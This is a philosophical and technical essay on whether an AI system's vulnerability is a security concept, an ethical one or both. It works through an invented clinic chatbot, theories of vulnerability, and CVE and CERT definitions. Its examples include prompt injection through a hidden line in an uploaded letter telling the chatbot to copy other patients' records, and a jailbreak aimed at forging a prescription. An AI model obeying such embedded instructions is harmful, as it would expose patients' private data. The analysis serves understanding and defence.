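# Is the vulnerability of an AI system a security concept, an ethical concept, or both?

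## What "vulnerability" means in computer security and in ethics

Vulnerability is susceptibility to harm, damage or misuse. In computer security, the word means a weakness in a system that someone can exploit to break its security, such as a login page that admits any visitor who leaves the password blank. In moral philosophy, medicine and law, it means that a being is liable to be harmed or wronged, which can give others duties towards it. Children and prisoners are the usual examples. People use both senses when discussing AI systems. Engineers call a chatbot vulnerable when an attacker can trick it into giving up private data, and ethicists call its users vulnerable when they are likely to trust it too much. One fault can involve both kinds of vulnerability, since the private data may belong to the users. Calling an AI system vulnerable may therefore be a judgement about security, a moral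 judgement, or both.

### The vocabulary of computer security

Security engineers begin with an asset, meaning anything worth protecting, such as a file, a machine or a service that people rely on. An adversary is a person or group that deliberately tries to make a system fail or misbehave. A vulnerability is a weakness that gives the adversary an opening, and exploiting it means using it to cause an effect that the system's defender does not want. Suppose a hospital's records database still accepts the factory password. The records are the asset, a thief who hopes to sell them is the adversary, and the factory password is the vulnerability, which the thief exploits by typing it in. AI adds more assets to protect, among which Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, count the trained model, the data behind it and the computers that run it.

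Engineers usually define security by three properties, called the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct and that nobody alters them without authority. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Some lists are longer. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, also includes accountability, authenticity and reliability. Some philosophers reject the triad as a definition of security, but it remains the usual starting point.

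Not every defect is a vulnerability. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes under *weakness* any "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior". A misspelt menu might qualify, even though an attacker could not exploit it. NIST's *vulnerability* entry contains more than a dozen definitions from US government documents, and they differ on what makes a weakness a vulnerability. Some require that a person could exploit the weakness to violate the system's security policy, the rules about who may do what. Others include weaknesses that could cause harm by accident, as in "a weakness that can be exploited or triggered to produce an adverse effect". The shortest definition is "the inability to withstand adversity", which could describe a person as well as a computer.

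Other definitions divide along the same line. On its *Vulnerability* page, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The page also says, more plainly, that a vulnerability lets an attacker do things they otherwise could not. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, the definition requires both a malicious actor and harm. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* borrows a definition from an international standard in which the harm falls on "a system or organization". If a thief published a patient's diagnosis, that definition would cover the patient only through the hospital's losses.

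### Models, systems and a clinic's chatbot

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. It takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text. Some models also accept images. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the output is good enough, and not from written rules.

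An AI system is the model plus everything around it. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, use "model" to mean only the numbers that training produces, and count sensors, hardware and ordinary software as parts of the system. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, add instructions, stored memory, tools and the human operators. They note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in one that can write to a database.

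In an invented example, a small clinic puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions. It rents a language model from a developer and writes standing instructions for it to be courteous, explain appointments and medicines, and send emergencies to a nurse. The clinic's software connects the model to tools for searching patients' records, booking appointments and messaging staff. The software also supplies data, including the clinic's leaflets and any letters that patients upload. The clinic wants the chatbot to open only the record of the patient who has logged in, but the technician who set it up gave its account permission to open every record. The model alone holds no records and cannot send messages, so it can leak or change things only through the system it is part of.

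Four terms describe ways in which such a chatbot can go wrong:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on AI, mention stop signs that image classifiers took for speed limit signs. If the clinic's chatbot accepted photographs, a doctored picture of a rash might do the same.
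- Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in material that a language model processes, which the model then follows. Someone could upload a referral letter containing a line, in white type on a white page, that directs the chatbot to copy other patients' records into its reply.
- A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A visitor might coax the clinic's chatbot into explaining how to forge a prescription.
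- A hallucination is false output that a model states as if it were true. A patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and reads a fluent, confident reply that they are, when they are not.

Researchers' definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. When a user types hostile instructions into the chat box, NIST calls it direct prompt injection, but the user's aim may well be a jailbreak. Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two by what the attacker achieves: a jailbreak gets around safety rules, while an injection makes the system treat the attacker's words as instructions, for any purpose. The more important difference here is that hallucination, unlike the other three, can occur without an attacker.

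### Safety and security

That difference is the common basis for distinguishing safety from security. Lin and colleagues argue that safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate attack. They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to see if the two match. The checksum doesn't protect against a forger, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect forgery, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The message is corrupted in both cases, but the tool she needs depends on whether someone intended the corruption. Lin and colleagues also give the examples of a model that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, which is a safety problem, and a model that an attacker manipulates by prompt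 injection, which is a security problem.

By that test, the wrong answer about the two medicines is a safety matter and the doctored referral letter is a security matter. But Lin and colleagues themselves complain that usage is not uniform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", so safety also covers harm caused by attackers, and security covers only resilience against technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaked code. On those definitions, the leak through the referral letter is both a security failure and a safety failure. Lin and colleagues count part of ethics as safety, namely work on biases that have unfair effects. In ordinary usage, though, "safety" and "ethics" are not synonyms. A chatbot that was polite and accurate with all patients but slower to answer one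 ethnic group would wrong people without endangering anybody.

### The moral sense

In ethics the vulnerable party is usually a person. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, found that writers on medical ethics connect vulnerability with the risk of harm and exploitation and with a limited capacity for autonomy, or running one's own life. They report that it is commonly defined as being at increased risk of harm or less able to protect oneself. Some writers hold that every human being is vulnerable, since everyone has a body that can fail and depends on other people; others keep the word for groups that need special protection. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), on AI that imitates a human companion, takes the universal view and adds that circumstances such as bereavement, poverty or isolation can deepen the condition, as can a remedy that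 makes matters worse. On either view, calling people vulnerable implies that others owe them care. The clinic's patients are ill, often worried, and seldom able to check what they read about a drug, which gives the clinic a reason to take more care with its chatbot than a shoe shop would need to.

People who call a chatbot vulnerable normally mean that its software has a weakness, and people who call a patient vulnerable mean that a clinic owes the patient something. The EU AI Act uses the word in both senses. Its preamble describes AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Article 5(1)(b), quoted in a blog post on the law (Oxford University Press, 2024), prohibits such systems when their aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour, and it also covers vulnerabilities due to social or economic situation. *Recital 76* is about cybersecurity,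 and it refers to "malicious third parties" exploiting the AI system's own vulnerabilities.

### Four possible answers

One could hold that the vulnerability of an AI system is purely a security concept. Ethics would come in afterwards, for example when a clinic using the system decides how much a weakness matters and what it owes the patients it has exposed. This view gains support if engineers can find and describe vulnerabilities by referring only to adversaries and policies, and if they don't use the word for harmful faults that involve no attacker. Vassilev and colleagues do something close to this when they leave flaws "such as inaccuracy" out of their guide. That is only modest evidence, because they were setting the scope of a field of study (attacks on machine learning), not defining vulnerability in general. The view loses support if the policy that a weakness violates rests on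 a moral choice about whose interests the system should serve, or if no one can recognise an attack without making such a choice. Musser and colleagues describe a person whose sunglasses defeat a facial recognition system. It is hard to tell by examining the software whether that person exploited a vulnerability or was just wearing sunglasses because it was sunny.

On the opposite view, the concept is entirely ethical, and a weakness is a vulnerability only because it exposes someone to harm or wrong. That someone need not be the AI system, so the view does not require that the system can suffer. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) leans toward this view. It relates safety and robustness to non-maleficence, the medical principle of doing no harm, and lists vulnerabilities next to unintended side effects as sources of harmful behaviour. But a catalogue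 of ethical requirements is likely to use ethical terms anyway, and even its account of vulnerability includes an adversary. Better evidence would be a finding that weaknesses stop counting as vulnerabilities when nobody could be hurt. Ordinary usage seems to suggest otherwise. If the police read a kidnapping gang's messages through a flaw in the gang's server, the flaw is still a vulnerability, though few people would think the gang had been wronged.

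A more accommodating answer is that there is one concept with a security part and an ethical part. In *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, the philosopher Paul Formosa offers a general form that might cover both: something is susceptible to some harm, injury, failure or misuse from something else. His examples include a person who may be assaulted, a vase that may break and an argument that an opponent may refute. A rock does not qualify, since nothing that happens to it counts as bad for it. The chatbot fits the form, with a data leak as the harm and a thief as the source, and so does the patient, with a wrong dose as the harm and the chatbot as the source. Some technical writers already use the word broadly enough to suit this answer. Natanzi and Tang allow that a vulnerability may be "accidentally triggered" and add safety, privacy and fairness to the three traditional objectives.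 *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, treats hallucination alongside adversarial weakness under the heading of intrinsic security. This answer would be weaker if the single concept were too broad to be useful. A form that covers vases and arguments may show only that many things can go wrong in many ways. If people who fix AI systems have to split the concept back into its parts before they can decide what to do, the single concept does not help them much.

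Finally, "vulnerability" may be one word for two concepts. The EU AI Act is some evidence for this, because its drafters wrote about both vulnerable people and vulnerable systems, and the context makes clear which they mean. Each kind of vulnerability can also exist without the other. A frightened patient remains vulnerable even when the clinic's software is flawless, and a chatbot running on a test server with made-up records can have a serious security hole that endangers no one. The clinic also protects the patient for the patient's own sake, but protects the chatbot for the sake of other things. However, the two uses are more closely related than the "bank" of a river and a savings "bank", and the drafters chose the verb "exploit" for both. The case for two concepts would be much weaker if the uses turned out to depend on each other, so that judging how vulnerable the clinic's chatbot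 is required knowing how much its patients rely on it.

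## What makes a system vulnerable

Someone judging how vulnerable the clinic's chatbot is might need to know about its patients and likely attackers, or might only need to examine the software. Which is true depends partly on what kind of property vulnerability is. A stone has the same mass wherever it lies, but a house is remote only because of where the other houses are. Philosophers disagree about whether vulnerability is more like mass or more like remoteness, and they have argued mostly about human beings. *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability* (Armstrong, 2017) extended the debate to institutions and ecosystems, and was apparently the first paper to do so systematically. Software is another useful case because people can copy it exactly and run the copies in different places.

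### A permanent condition or a matter of circumstance

Armstrong uses the name "ontological account" for the view that everyone with a body is vulnerable, because this view makes vulnerability part of what a human being is. Its defenders accept that an infant is more vulnerable than an adult, but they think nobody is ever completely invulnerable. Some would not want anyone to be, since people who love each other have to risk getting hurt. The account has the advantage of giving everyone a claim to moral concern.

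Other philosophers think that vulnerability comes from circumstances. Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), describes it as "being under threat of harm", which implies some agent, actual or metaphorical, that could cause the harm. A full description therefore names the person, the agent and the interest at stake. For example, a tenant is vulnerable to a landlord over housing until the tenancy ends. Others who hold this view use the word only for people at higher than normal risk. Their account is better at identifying who needs extra help.

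Both accounts have problems. If everyone is vulnerable, calling someone vulnerable doesn't single them out, and critics of medical research guidelines have complained that the lists of "vulnerable" groups grew until they covered nearly everybody. The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie objects that if only circumstances count, people overlook frailties that all humans share and that much of everyday morality responds to. Armstrong adds the puzzle that "vulnerable" seems to refer both to a fact that could not be otherwise and to a relation that comes and goes.

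People also talk about computers in both ways. Someone who says that no software is perfectly secure is speaking like the ontological philosophers, while a technician who reports that the chatbot's account can open every patient's record is describing a circumstance. The claim about all software is probably true, but it doesn't identify anything the technician can fix.

### Inherent, situational and pathogenic vulnerability

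Rogers and colleagues think both camps have noticed something real, and sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, needs and feelings, and from depending on other people. It varies with age, health and the support a person has. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's social, economic or physical surroundings. Their example is a family that a flood has driven from its home. With insurance and government help, the family may be vulnerable for a few weeks. In a poor country without either, the same flood could leave the family vulnerable more or less permanently.

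Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships and unjust institutions, or from a remedy that makes matters worse. For instance, people with cognitive disabilities need carers, and some carers abuse them. Rogers and colleagues also include the Australian government's 2007 intervention in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, which was meant to protect children from sexual abuse but, in their view, created new vulnerabilities.

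Rogers and colleagues also distinguish between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability. Everyone is dispositionally vulnerable to hunger because anyone could go hungry, but most people in rich countries are not occurrently vulnerable to it because they have enough to eat. Rogers and colleagues think that people who are occurrently vulnerable need support now, while others need measures that stop a possible harm from becoming a present one.

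The clinic's patients can be vulnerable in all of these ways. *The concept of vulnerability in medical ethics and philosophy* (Boldt, 2019) describes how illness makes patients vulnerable physically, emotionally and cognitively. They are cognitively vulnerable because a serious diagnosis is hard to understand and may upset their ideas of what makes life good. A newly diagnosed patient who consults the chatbot at midnight is ill, frightened and unsure what the words mean. The patient also lives alone and the surgery is closed, which adds situational vulnerability. Suppose the clinic then shuts its telephone line to spare patients the long wait, and sends everyone to the chatbot. Patients who type badly or speak little English are now worse off because of a measure meant to help them, which is pathogenic vulnerability.

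The same categories roughly fit the chatbot's own weaknesses. A language model receives the clinic's instructions and a stranger's letter as one stream of text, which looks like an inherent weakness. The account that gives the chatbot too much access is a situational one. If the technician tried to catch attackers by saving every conversation in a poorly protected file, the remedy would create a new weakness, which would resemble pathogenic vulnerability. The comparison helps in deciding what to repair, but it leaves out the abuse or oppression of a person, which is what makes most pathogenic cases so bad.

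Armstrong thinks the taxonomy sorts moral problems well but doubts that it describes a single concept. Inherent and situational vulnerability seem to be different things. Inherent vulnerability is the mere possibility of suffering harm, while situational vulnerability, as these writers use it, is often a higher risk of harm than some baseline.

### Vulnerability as a disposition

A disposition is a property that shows itself only in certain circumstances. A fragile glass may sit in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking, and it is fragile the whole time. Martin, Tavaglione and Hurst (2014), in *Resolving the conflict*, argue that vulnerability works like this, and that the ontological and circumstantial accounts are therefore compatible. Armstrong reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

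1. A being is vulnerable if it has welfare interests, such as an interest in staying healthy, or agency interests, such as an interest in making its own choices, and something could frustrate them.
2. It has these interests intrinsically, that is, because of what it is and whatever its surroundings. So every such being is vulnerable all the time.
3. Vulnerability is a disposition, so a being can have it without suffering any harm. The vulnerability manifests itself when something does frustrate an interest.
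4. Circumstances affect how likely that is. People in bad circumstances have the same vulnerability as everyone else, with a higher chance that it will manifest itself.

On this view, the ontological philosophers are right about who is vulnerable, and the circumstantial philosophers are right about who is likely to suffer. A glass on the edge of a table is no more fragile than one in a padded box, but it is more likely to break. Martin and colleagues define the "particularly vulnerable" in health care as patients whose interests other people are more likely to consider unjustly. These patients deserve no more than others, but they need special protection because they would otherwise probably get less than everyone is due.

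Armstrong accepts that vulnerability is a disposition but, drawing on a 2003 paper by the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick, rejects the claim that it is intrinsic. McKitrick argues that if one of two perfect duplicates can have a disposition that the other lacks under the same laws of nature, the disposition is extrinsic, meaning that it depends on the object's relations to other things. She describes a city protected by a missile defence system outside the city limits. When someone switches the system off, the city becomes vulnerable, although nothing inside it has changed. Similarly, a person walking with bodyguards is less vulnerable than the same person walking alone.

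A defender of Martin and colleagues could reply that the city was vulnerable all along, and that the shield only kept its vulnerability from showing, as the padded box does with the glass's fragility. Armstrong considers a version of this reply, which holds that outside facts are only part of the circumstances in which a disposition shows itself, and answers with another of McKitrick's examples. Bill Clinton is recognisable only because he lives in a world where he is famous. Without his fame he would not be recognisable at all, whereas good lighting or the lack of a disguise only affects whether someone recognises him in a particular encounter.

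In Armstrong's own example, all patients have an interest in speaking to their doctors in their native language. Where everybody speaks one language, it would be strange to call them vulnerable to being addressed in another. A patient who moves abroad becomes vulnerable in this way, although their interests have not changed. The example is persuasive, but it depends on how low a risk has to be before people stop calling it vulnerability. Someone who thinks that any possibility of harm is enough could say that the patient was always vulnerable in this respect and had merely been lucky.

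An object's internal structure still matters on Armstrong's account. A plastic cup on the edge of a table is not vulnerable in the way that a glass is. The glass is vulnerable because of both its molecular structure and its position. Armstrong would say that if the glass were moved somewhere safe, it would still be fragile but no longer vulnerable.

The hardest case for this account is a vulnerability that seems to lie entirely within the body, such as a tendency to brain aneurysms. After reviewers objected, Armstrong withdrew an earlier claim that vulnerability depends wholly on extrinsic properties. In the revised paper, Armstrong sets such cases aside as uninteresting for moral theory, arguing that nobody can predict or prevent them. That seems hasty, because doctors can find some aneurysms with a scan and treat them before they burst. When they can, the weakness inside the patient's head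 becomes morally interesting. The same could be true of a defect inside a model that its developer knows how to reduce.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a disposition can be extrinsic. David Lewis and George Molnar, among others, held that all dispositions are intrinsic, and the philosopher Park argues that neither McKitrick's definition of an extrinsic disposition nor her examples succeed. If Park is right, people should perhaps say that the city is always vulnerable and is sometimes well defended. Much of the practical advice would stay the same, since both sides agree that the city needs its shield. But they would disagree about whether switching off the shield makes the city vulnerable or only leaves it undefended, and that affects how to describe a piece of software.

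### One model in two places

In McKitrick's test, people imagine perfect duplicates, but software can actually be duplicated perfectly. Suppose a student downloads the language model that the clinic uses and runs it on a laptop with no tools or patient data. The student and the clinic both give it the referral letter with the hidden line about copying other patients' records, and both copies produce a request to open those records. On the laptop, nothing receives the request, and the student sees a puzzling line of text. At the clinic, the surrounding software carries out the request, and another patient's diagnosis appears on the screen.

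The two copies consist of exactly the same numbers, so their tendency to act on instructions in a letter is intrinsic, like the fragility of the glass. The danger to the records is extrinsic. The technician could remove much of it without changing the model, by letting the chatbot's account open only the record of the patient who has logged in. A hidden instruction might still make the chatbot send a false message to staff, but that is a different vulnerability, which comes from its connection to the messaging tool.

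"This model is vulnerable" is therefore usually an incomplete statement, because it leaves out what the model is vulnerable to and what it is connected to. *Building Trust* (2024), a paper on security and safety in AI, defines an AI security vulnerability as an exploitable flaw in an AI system that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, and explains that the word "system" is deliberate. For example, a model may be able to produce unsafe images, but if the application that contains it never uses it to make images, the flaw is not a vulnerability in that application.

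*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of AI risks, carried out over three rounds in late 2025. The 272 experts who took part gave ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's responses and then revised their own. One of them held the same view more strongly, writing that the vulnerability is in the AI system and not in the model, and that whoever deploys the system has to manage it, since nobody should expect a system to secure itself. This expert was objecting to the panel's consensus that model developers bear the main responsibility for security vulnerabilities.

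Another expert in the same study blamed the architecture, arguing that language models have an inherent flaw because they process every prompt the same way, whether it comes from an administrator or a user, and that the only protection is external safeguards, which will sometimes fail. If Armstrong is right, the two experts may not disagree much. The architecture would make the system vulnerable when someone connects it to valuable things, as the structure of glass makes a tumbler vulnerable on the edge of a table. The experts could still disagree about who should fix the problem. A developer might reduce the flaw for every customer at once, whereas the clinic can only limit the damage in its own building.

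The case for putting vulnerabilities in the model is stronger than the example of the laptop suggests. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, found that vendors' policies define 41% of AI-specific vulnerabilities in terms of exploits against models. Besides prompt injection and jailbreaks, these include model extraction, which means copying a model by studying its answers. The attacker steals the model itself, so there is something to steal even if the model isn't connected to a database. Musser and colleagues define AI vulnerabilities to include both weaknesses in the mathematics of a model and those that arise when the model interacts with other components, though they attribute both to the AI system.

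A model can also contain private data. If a developer had trained it on real patients' letters and it had memorised some of them, the copy on the student's laptop might reveal a diagnosis even without a database. Whether anyone could obtain the letter would still depend on who could use the model. But it would be natural to call this model vulnerable, because every copy would contain both the private data and the weakness that could expose it. Calling a model vulnerable seems most reasonable when the thing at risk is in the model, and most misleading when it is elsewhere in the system.

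### Whether only beings with interests can be vulnerable

This report has so far treated the chatbot as vulnerable without arguing that it is. According to Martin and colleagues, it probably isn't. They distinguish between "x is vulnerable to y", where "vulnerable" means little more than "susceptible", and "x is vulnerable" without qualification. Only beings with welfare or agency interests are vulnerable in the unqualified sense. A chatbot may be susceptible to prompt injection, but if nothing can go well or badly for the chatbot itself, it is not a vulnerable being. If this is right, security engineers and moral philosophers use the word "vulnerable" for different concepts.

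Armstrong objects that the distinction assumes unqualified vulnerability is intrinsic, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong instead holds that vulnerability belongs to things with "needs, interests, or integrity", and that an object is vulnerable if it is disposed to suffer harm or damage in certain circumstances. This definition covers ecosystems threatened by pollution, national minorities threatened by assimilation, and institutions threatened by a hostile takeover. None of these has a body in the way a person does. Armstrong therefore argues that the ontological account must be wrong, because groups are plainly vulnerable and the account cannot explain how.

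A critic could answer that people who call an institution vulnerable are really worried about the citizens who need it. Armstrong's reviewers raised a related objection to an earlier draft, which had credited institutions and ecosystems with interests, and one of them worried about misleading metaphors that treat such things as human. Armstrong responded by adding "damaged" to the definition and allowing integrity as an alternative to interests. The revised definition can also apply to software, since an attacker who alters the chatbot's standing instructions has damaged it, whether or not it has interests.

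But "integrity" has a slightly different meaning here than in the CIA triad, where it rules out unauthorised changes. A forest can be damaged regardless of what any authority thinks, but for a chatbot, someone has to say which changes count as damage, since an update and an act of sabotage may both rewrite the same instructions. The difference depends on what some person or organisation wanted the system to do. An account of vulnerability broad enough to cover software therefore needs a standard from outside the software, and ethics may enter through the choice of that standard.

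Even under the broader definition, not every vulnerability is a moral matter. Armstrong says that harm or damage is a wrong only in some circumstances, and that calling an institution vulnerable conveys moral information when the institution is morally valuable. The kidnapping gang's server is vulnerable under this definition, but its vulnerability wrongs nobody. According to Armstrong, Martin and colleagues make a similar distinction for people, holding that an accidental harm may create no moral obligation. If a patient has an allergic reaction that no one could have foreseen, the patient's vulnerability has led to harm, but the clinic has not necessarily done wrong. If the allergy was recorded in the patient's notes and the clinic never checked them, the clinic has failed to give the patient's interests fair consideration.

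The verb "exploit" shows the same difference. Goodin defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. A thief who uses the chatbot's hidden weakness takes advantage of the chatbot, but it would be odd to say the thief is unfair to it. The thief is unfair to the patients and the clinic.

One can either follow Martin and colleagues and say that only patients are vulnerable and chatbots are merely susceptible, or follow Armstrong and say that both are vulnerable, but that the chatbot's vulnerability matters morally only because of its connection with people. Armstrong's version fits ordinary speech better and makes the cases easier to compare. Martin and colleagues' version keeps the patient's claim separate, so that nobody mistakes repairing a database for paying attention to a patient.

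### Whether an AI system could be wronged

Both descriptions assume that the chatbot has no interests of its own. An AI system that could suffer, or that cared about how its existence went, would meet Martin and colleagues' conditions and be vulnerable in the same sense as a patient. Whether any system meets those conditions depends on its mental life, since interests are usually taken to require conscious experience. Inspecting its software for security flaws will not answer that question.

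Saeri and colleagues include the welfare and rights of "potentially sentient" AI among the 24 risks they put to their panel, and 48 of the 272 experts said they had expertise in it. The study had trouble measuring this risk because none of its ten kinds of harm covered harm to AI systems, and its list of potentially vulnerable actors included only human roles and institutions. The researchers told experts to adapt the scale for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and some could not tell whether to rate harm to AI systems or harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts. These problems are limitations of the questionnaire, not evidence about whether AI systems can be wronged.

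Even if an AI system turned out to have interests, its moral vulnerability would differ from its security weaknesses. Stealing a patient's record through a chatbot harms the patient but may not affect the chatbot. The chatbot's lawful owner might also mistreat it without breaking any security rule.

### From dependence to a duty of protection

Even if the chatbot has no moral standing, its weaknesses may matter morally because of the people who rely on it. The argument for this goes as follows:

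1. Patients depend on the chatbot for advice about medicines and for appointments.
2. Attackers can make the chatbot give false advice or cancel appointments.
3. The clinic decides whether to use the chatbot, what to connect it to and how carefully to guard it, so the clinic can prevent much of this harm.
4. Anyone whose choices strongly affect the interests of people who depend on them owes those people protection.
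5. The clinic therefore owes its patients protection against attacks on the chatbot.

The fourth step is Goodin's principle of protecting the vulnerable. Rogers and colleagues explain that, for Goodin, most important duties do not arise from contracts or promises. They come from relationships of dependence, such as those between parents and children, and are mostly "things that just happen to you". The more one person can affect another's interests, the greater that person's responsibility. Goodin also argues for particular care where one party controls something the other needs and cannot get elsewhere, because this makes exploitation easy. A clinic that has shut its telephone line and offers appointments only through the chatbot is in that position.

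If the argument works, fixing a software weakness can be a duty the clinic owes its patients as well as a sensible way to protect its property. The argument could fail in several places.

A patient who uses the chatbot only to check opening hours, and who rings a pharmacist about medicines, would lose little if an attacker corrupted its answers. But someone who has never used the chatbot could still have their medical record leaked through it, because its account can read every record. Vulnerability to leaks therefore doesn't depend on whether a patient relies on the chatbot. The first step needs to be that the clinic's choices expose patients to harm, whether or not they use the chatbot. Goodin's principle can accommodate this, since it concerns how far one party's choices affect another's interests.

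One expert in the Delphi study drew a distinction that bears on the second step. The median expert rated AI users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. This expert disagreed, because attacks would harm users but developers and deployers are the ones exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues define exposure to include depending on AI systems, which supports the median rating. But the expert was right that an opening for an attacker is different from a person's susceptibility to harm. The argument needs both, and some route from one to the other. If a nurse reviewed all of the chatbot's advice before patients saw it, the chatbot would be just as open to a hidden instruction, but the patients would be much less likely to take the wrong dose.

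The third and fourth steps may point to more than one party. The developer's choices also affect patients, and the developer probably understands the model better than a small clinic does. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible for most of the 24 risks. But on privacy, one expert argued that responsibility falls first on the deployer, because it chooses the suppliers, sets access controls, decides how long to keep data and deals directly with users. The clinic is the deployer in this example, and it fits that description well.

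Under Goodin's principle, responsibility depends on who can help, not on the history of the relationship, so the principle does not settle who should act first. Rogers and colleagues side with the philosopher Eva Kittay, who objects that history matters. It seems relevant that the clinic's technician, not the developer, gave the chatbot permission to open every record. A version of the principle that took this into account would still give the developer duties, but it would give the clinic a special responsibility for the danger it created.

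A deeper objection is that the duty may have nothing to do with vulnerability. The clinic has promised confidentiality, and it would owe this even to a healthy, wealthy patient with an excellent lawyer. Samia Hurst, who co-wrote *Resolving the conflict*, argued in earlier work on medical research that vulnerability creates no specific obligations. In her view, the concept is useful because it draws attention to people whom others are likely to wrong and shows who should prevent it. On that reading, the clinic's duty rests on promises, fairness and the obligation not to cause harm, and the fourth step is not a basic moral principle.

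This objection seems largely right about confidentiality but less convincing about how much the clinic has to do. Two patients may have received the same promise of accurate advice, but if only one can check a dose with a relative who is a doctor, the clinic has more reason to make sure that the other reaches a nurse. Dependence can affect how strong a duty is and what it requires, even if the duty has a different source.

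Protection can also go too far. Rogers and colleagues criticise Goodin for concentrating on protecting the vulnerable and saying too little about their autonomy, which can encourage paternalism. The clinic could prevent an attacker from corrupting advice about medicines by having the chatbot refuse to discuss medicines, but some patients would lose information they wanted and could use. Boldt warns against imagining a weak patient and a carer who can supply all the necessary help. People with chronic diseases sometimes know more about living with them than their doctors do, and doctors are often uncertain. Patients may reasonably want a say in how much risk the clinic accepts on their behalf.

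The conclusion is about what the clinic owes its patients, but that does not make the second step a moral claim. A technician could confirm that step on a test server, where nobody is in danger. To find out how much harm the weakness could do at the clinic, the technician would also need to know which records and tools the chatbot can reach, who reads its answers, and whether those people have anyone else to ask.

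## Whose standard decides that a system is insecure

An update and an act of sabotage can look the same from inside the software, so engineers tell them apart by comparing what happened with a security policy. Under the CERT/CC definition, something is a vulnerability only if it lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", so a system with no policy, even an implicit one, would have no vulnerabilities.

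### Who writes the policy

An explicit policy is written down, such as a rule that only a ward's own staff may open its records. An implicit policy is one that people take for granted, such as the rule that strangers may not empty a bank customer's account. The clinic relies on both kinds. When the chatbot opens the wrong patient's file, it stays within the technician's written settings but violates the unwritten rule that patients see only their own files.

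The implicit policy is harder to find when nobody has fully specified how a system should behave. The developer's training examples and the clinic's page of instructions leave many situations open. Suppose a patient uploads a genuine letter from a specialist that ends "please book a blood test for next week", and the chatbot books one. As in a prompt injection attack, it has followed an instruction in an uploaded document, but most patients would be pleased. If a prankster had written the letter, the chatbot would have booked the test too. Musser and colleagues, who use the CERT definition, report "deep uncertainty" about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, though they allow that the problem may not be unique to AI.

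Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, looked for a policy that a trained model could violate. They asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Researchers who attack models usually start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and wants to achieve. Spring and colleagues think this is part of a security policy but far from a complete one. It describes the attacker but doesn't settle what users may do. They suggest that acceptable error rates might serve instead. Say a clinic accepts a rash classifier that misses one dangerous rash in a hundred. An attacker who can alter photographs so that it misses ninety in a hundred has violated the policy, even though nobody wrote a rule about any particular photograph.

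This could work for a classifier with one task, but a chatbot that explains, reassures and books appointments has no single error rate. Someone also has to choose the acceptable rate, and a clinic that wants to avoid unnecessary appointments might tolerate more missed rashes than its patients would.

Spring and colleagues tested the CVE rules on a flaw in gradient descent, a common way to train models. CERT/CC had published a note warning that attackers can make classifiers trained this way mislabel their inputs. Under the rules of the time, if a product's owner considered something a vulnerability, everyone else had to treat it as one, but nobody owns gradient descent. Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules still supported a CVE entry, although several of them and their colleagues at CERT/CC thought the flaw was better described as a general category of weakness.

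The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability by joining the CIA triad to CERT/CC's wording about policies. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other organisations in the programme "should" now agree; previously they had to. The supplier often also gets the first chance to assign the CVE number. If it refuses, or stays silent for 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a body higher up in the programme decides, and anyone may dispute the result. So the supplier's standard often comes first but need not prevail. The standard can also change over time. Under the rules, an unchanged product that sends data unencrypted may come to have a vulnerability because of "changes in attitudes" about doing so.

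These procedures determine who decides, but not what would make the decision correct. The technician's settings were a kind of policy, and a bad one. Calling a policy bad on security grounds requires an idea of security that is independent of the policy, and the CIA triad is the obvious candidate.

### The CIA triad as a definition

In *Defining Information Security*, the philosophers Lundgren and Möller (2017) ask what it means for information, or the system that holds it, to be secure. They take their wording of the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability from the international standard ISO 27000, where integrity means "accuracy and completeness" and availability means that authorised people can use the information on demand. Under a definition based on the triad, information is secure if and only if all its parts retain all three properties.

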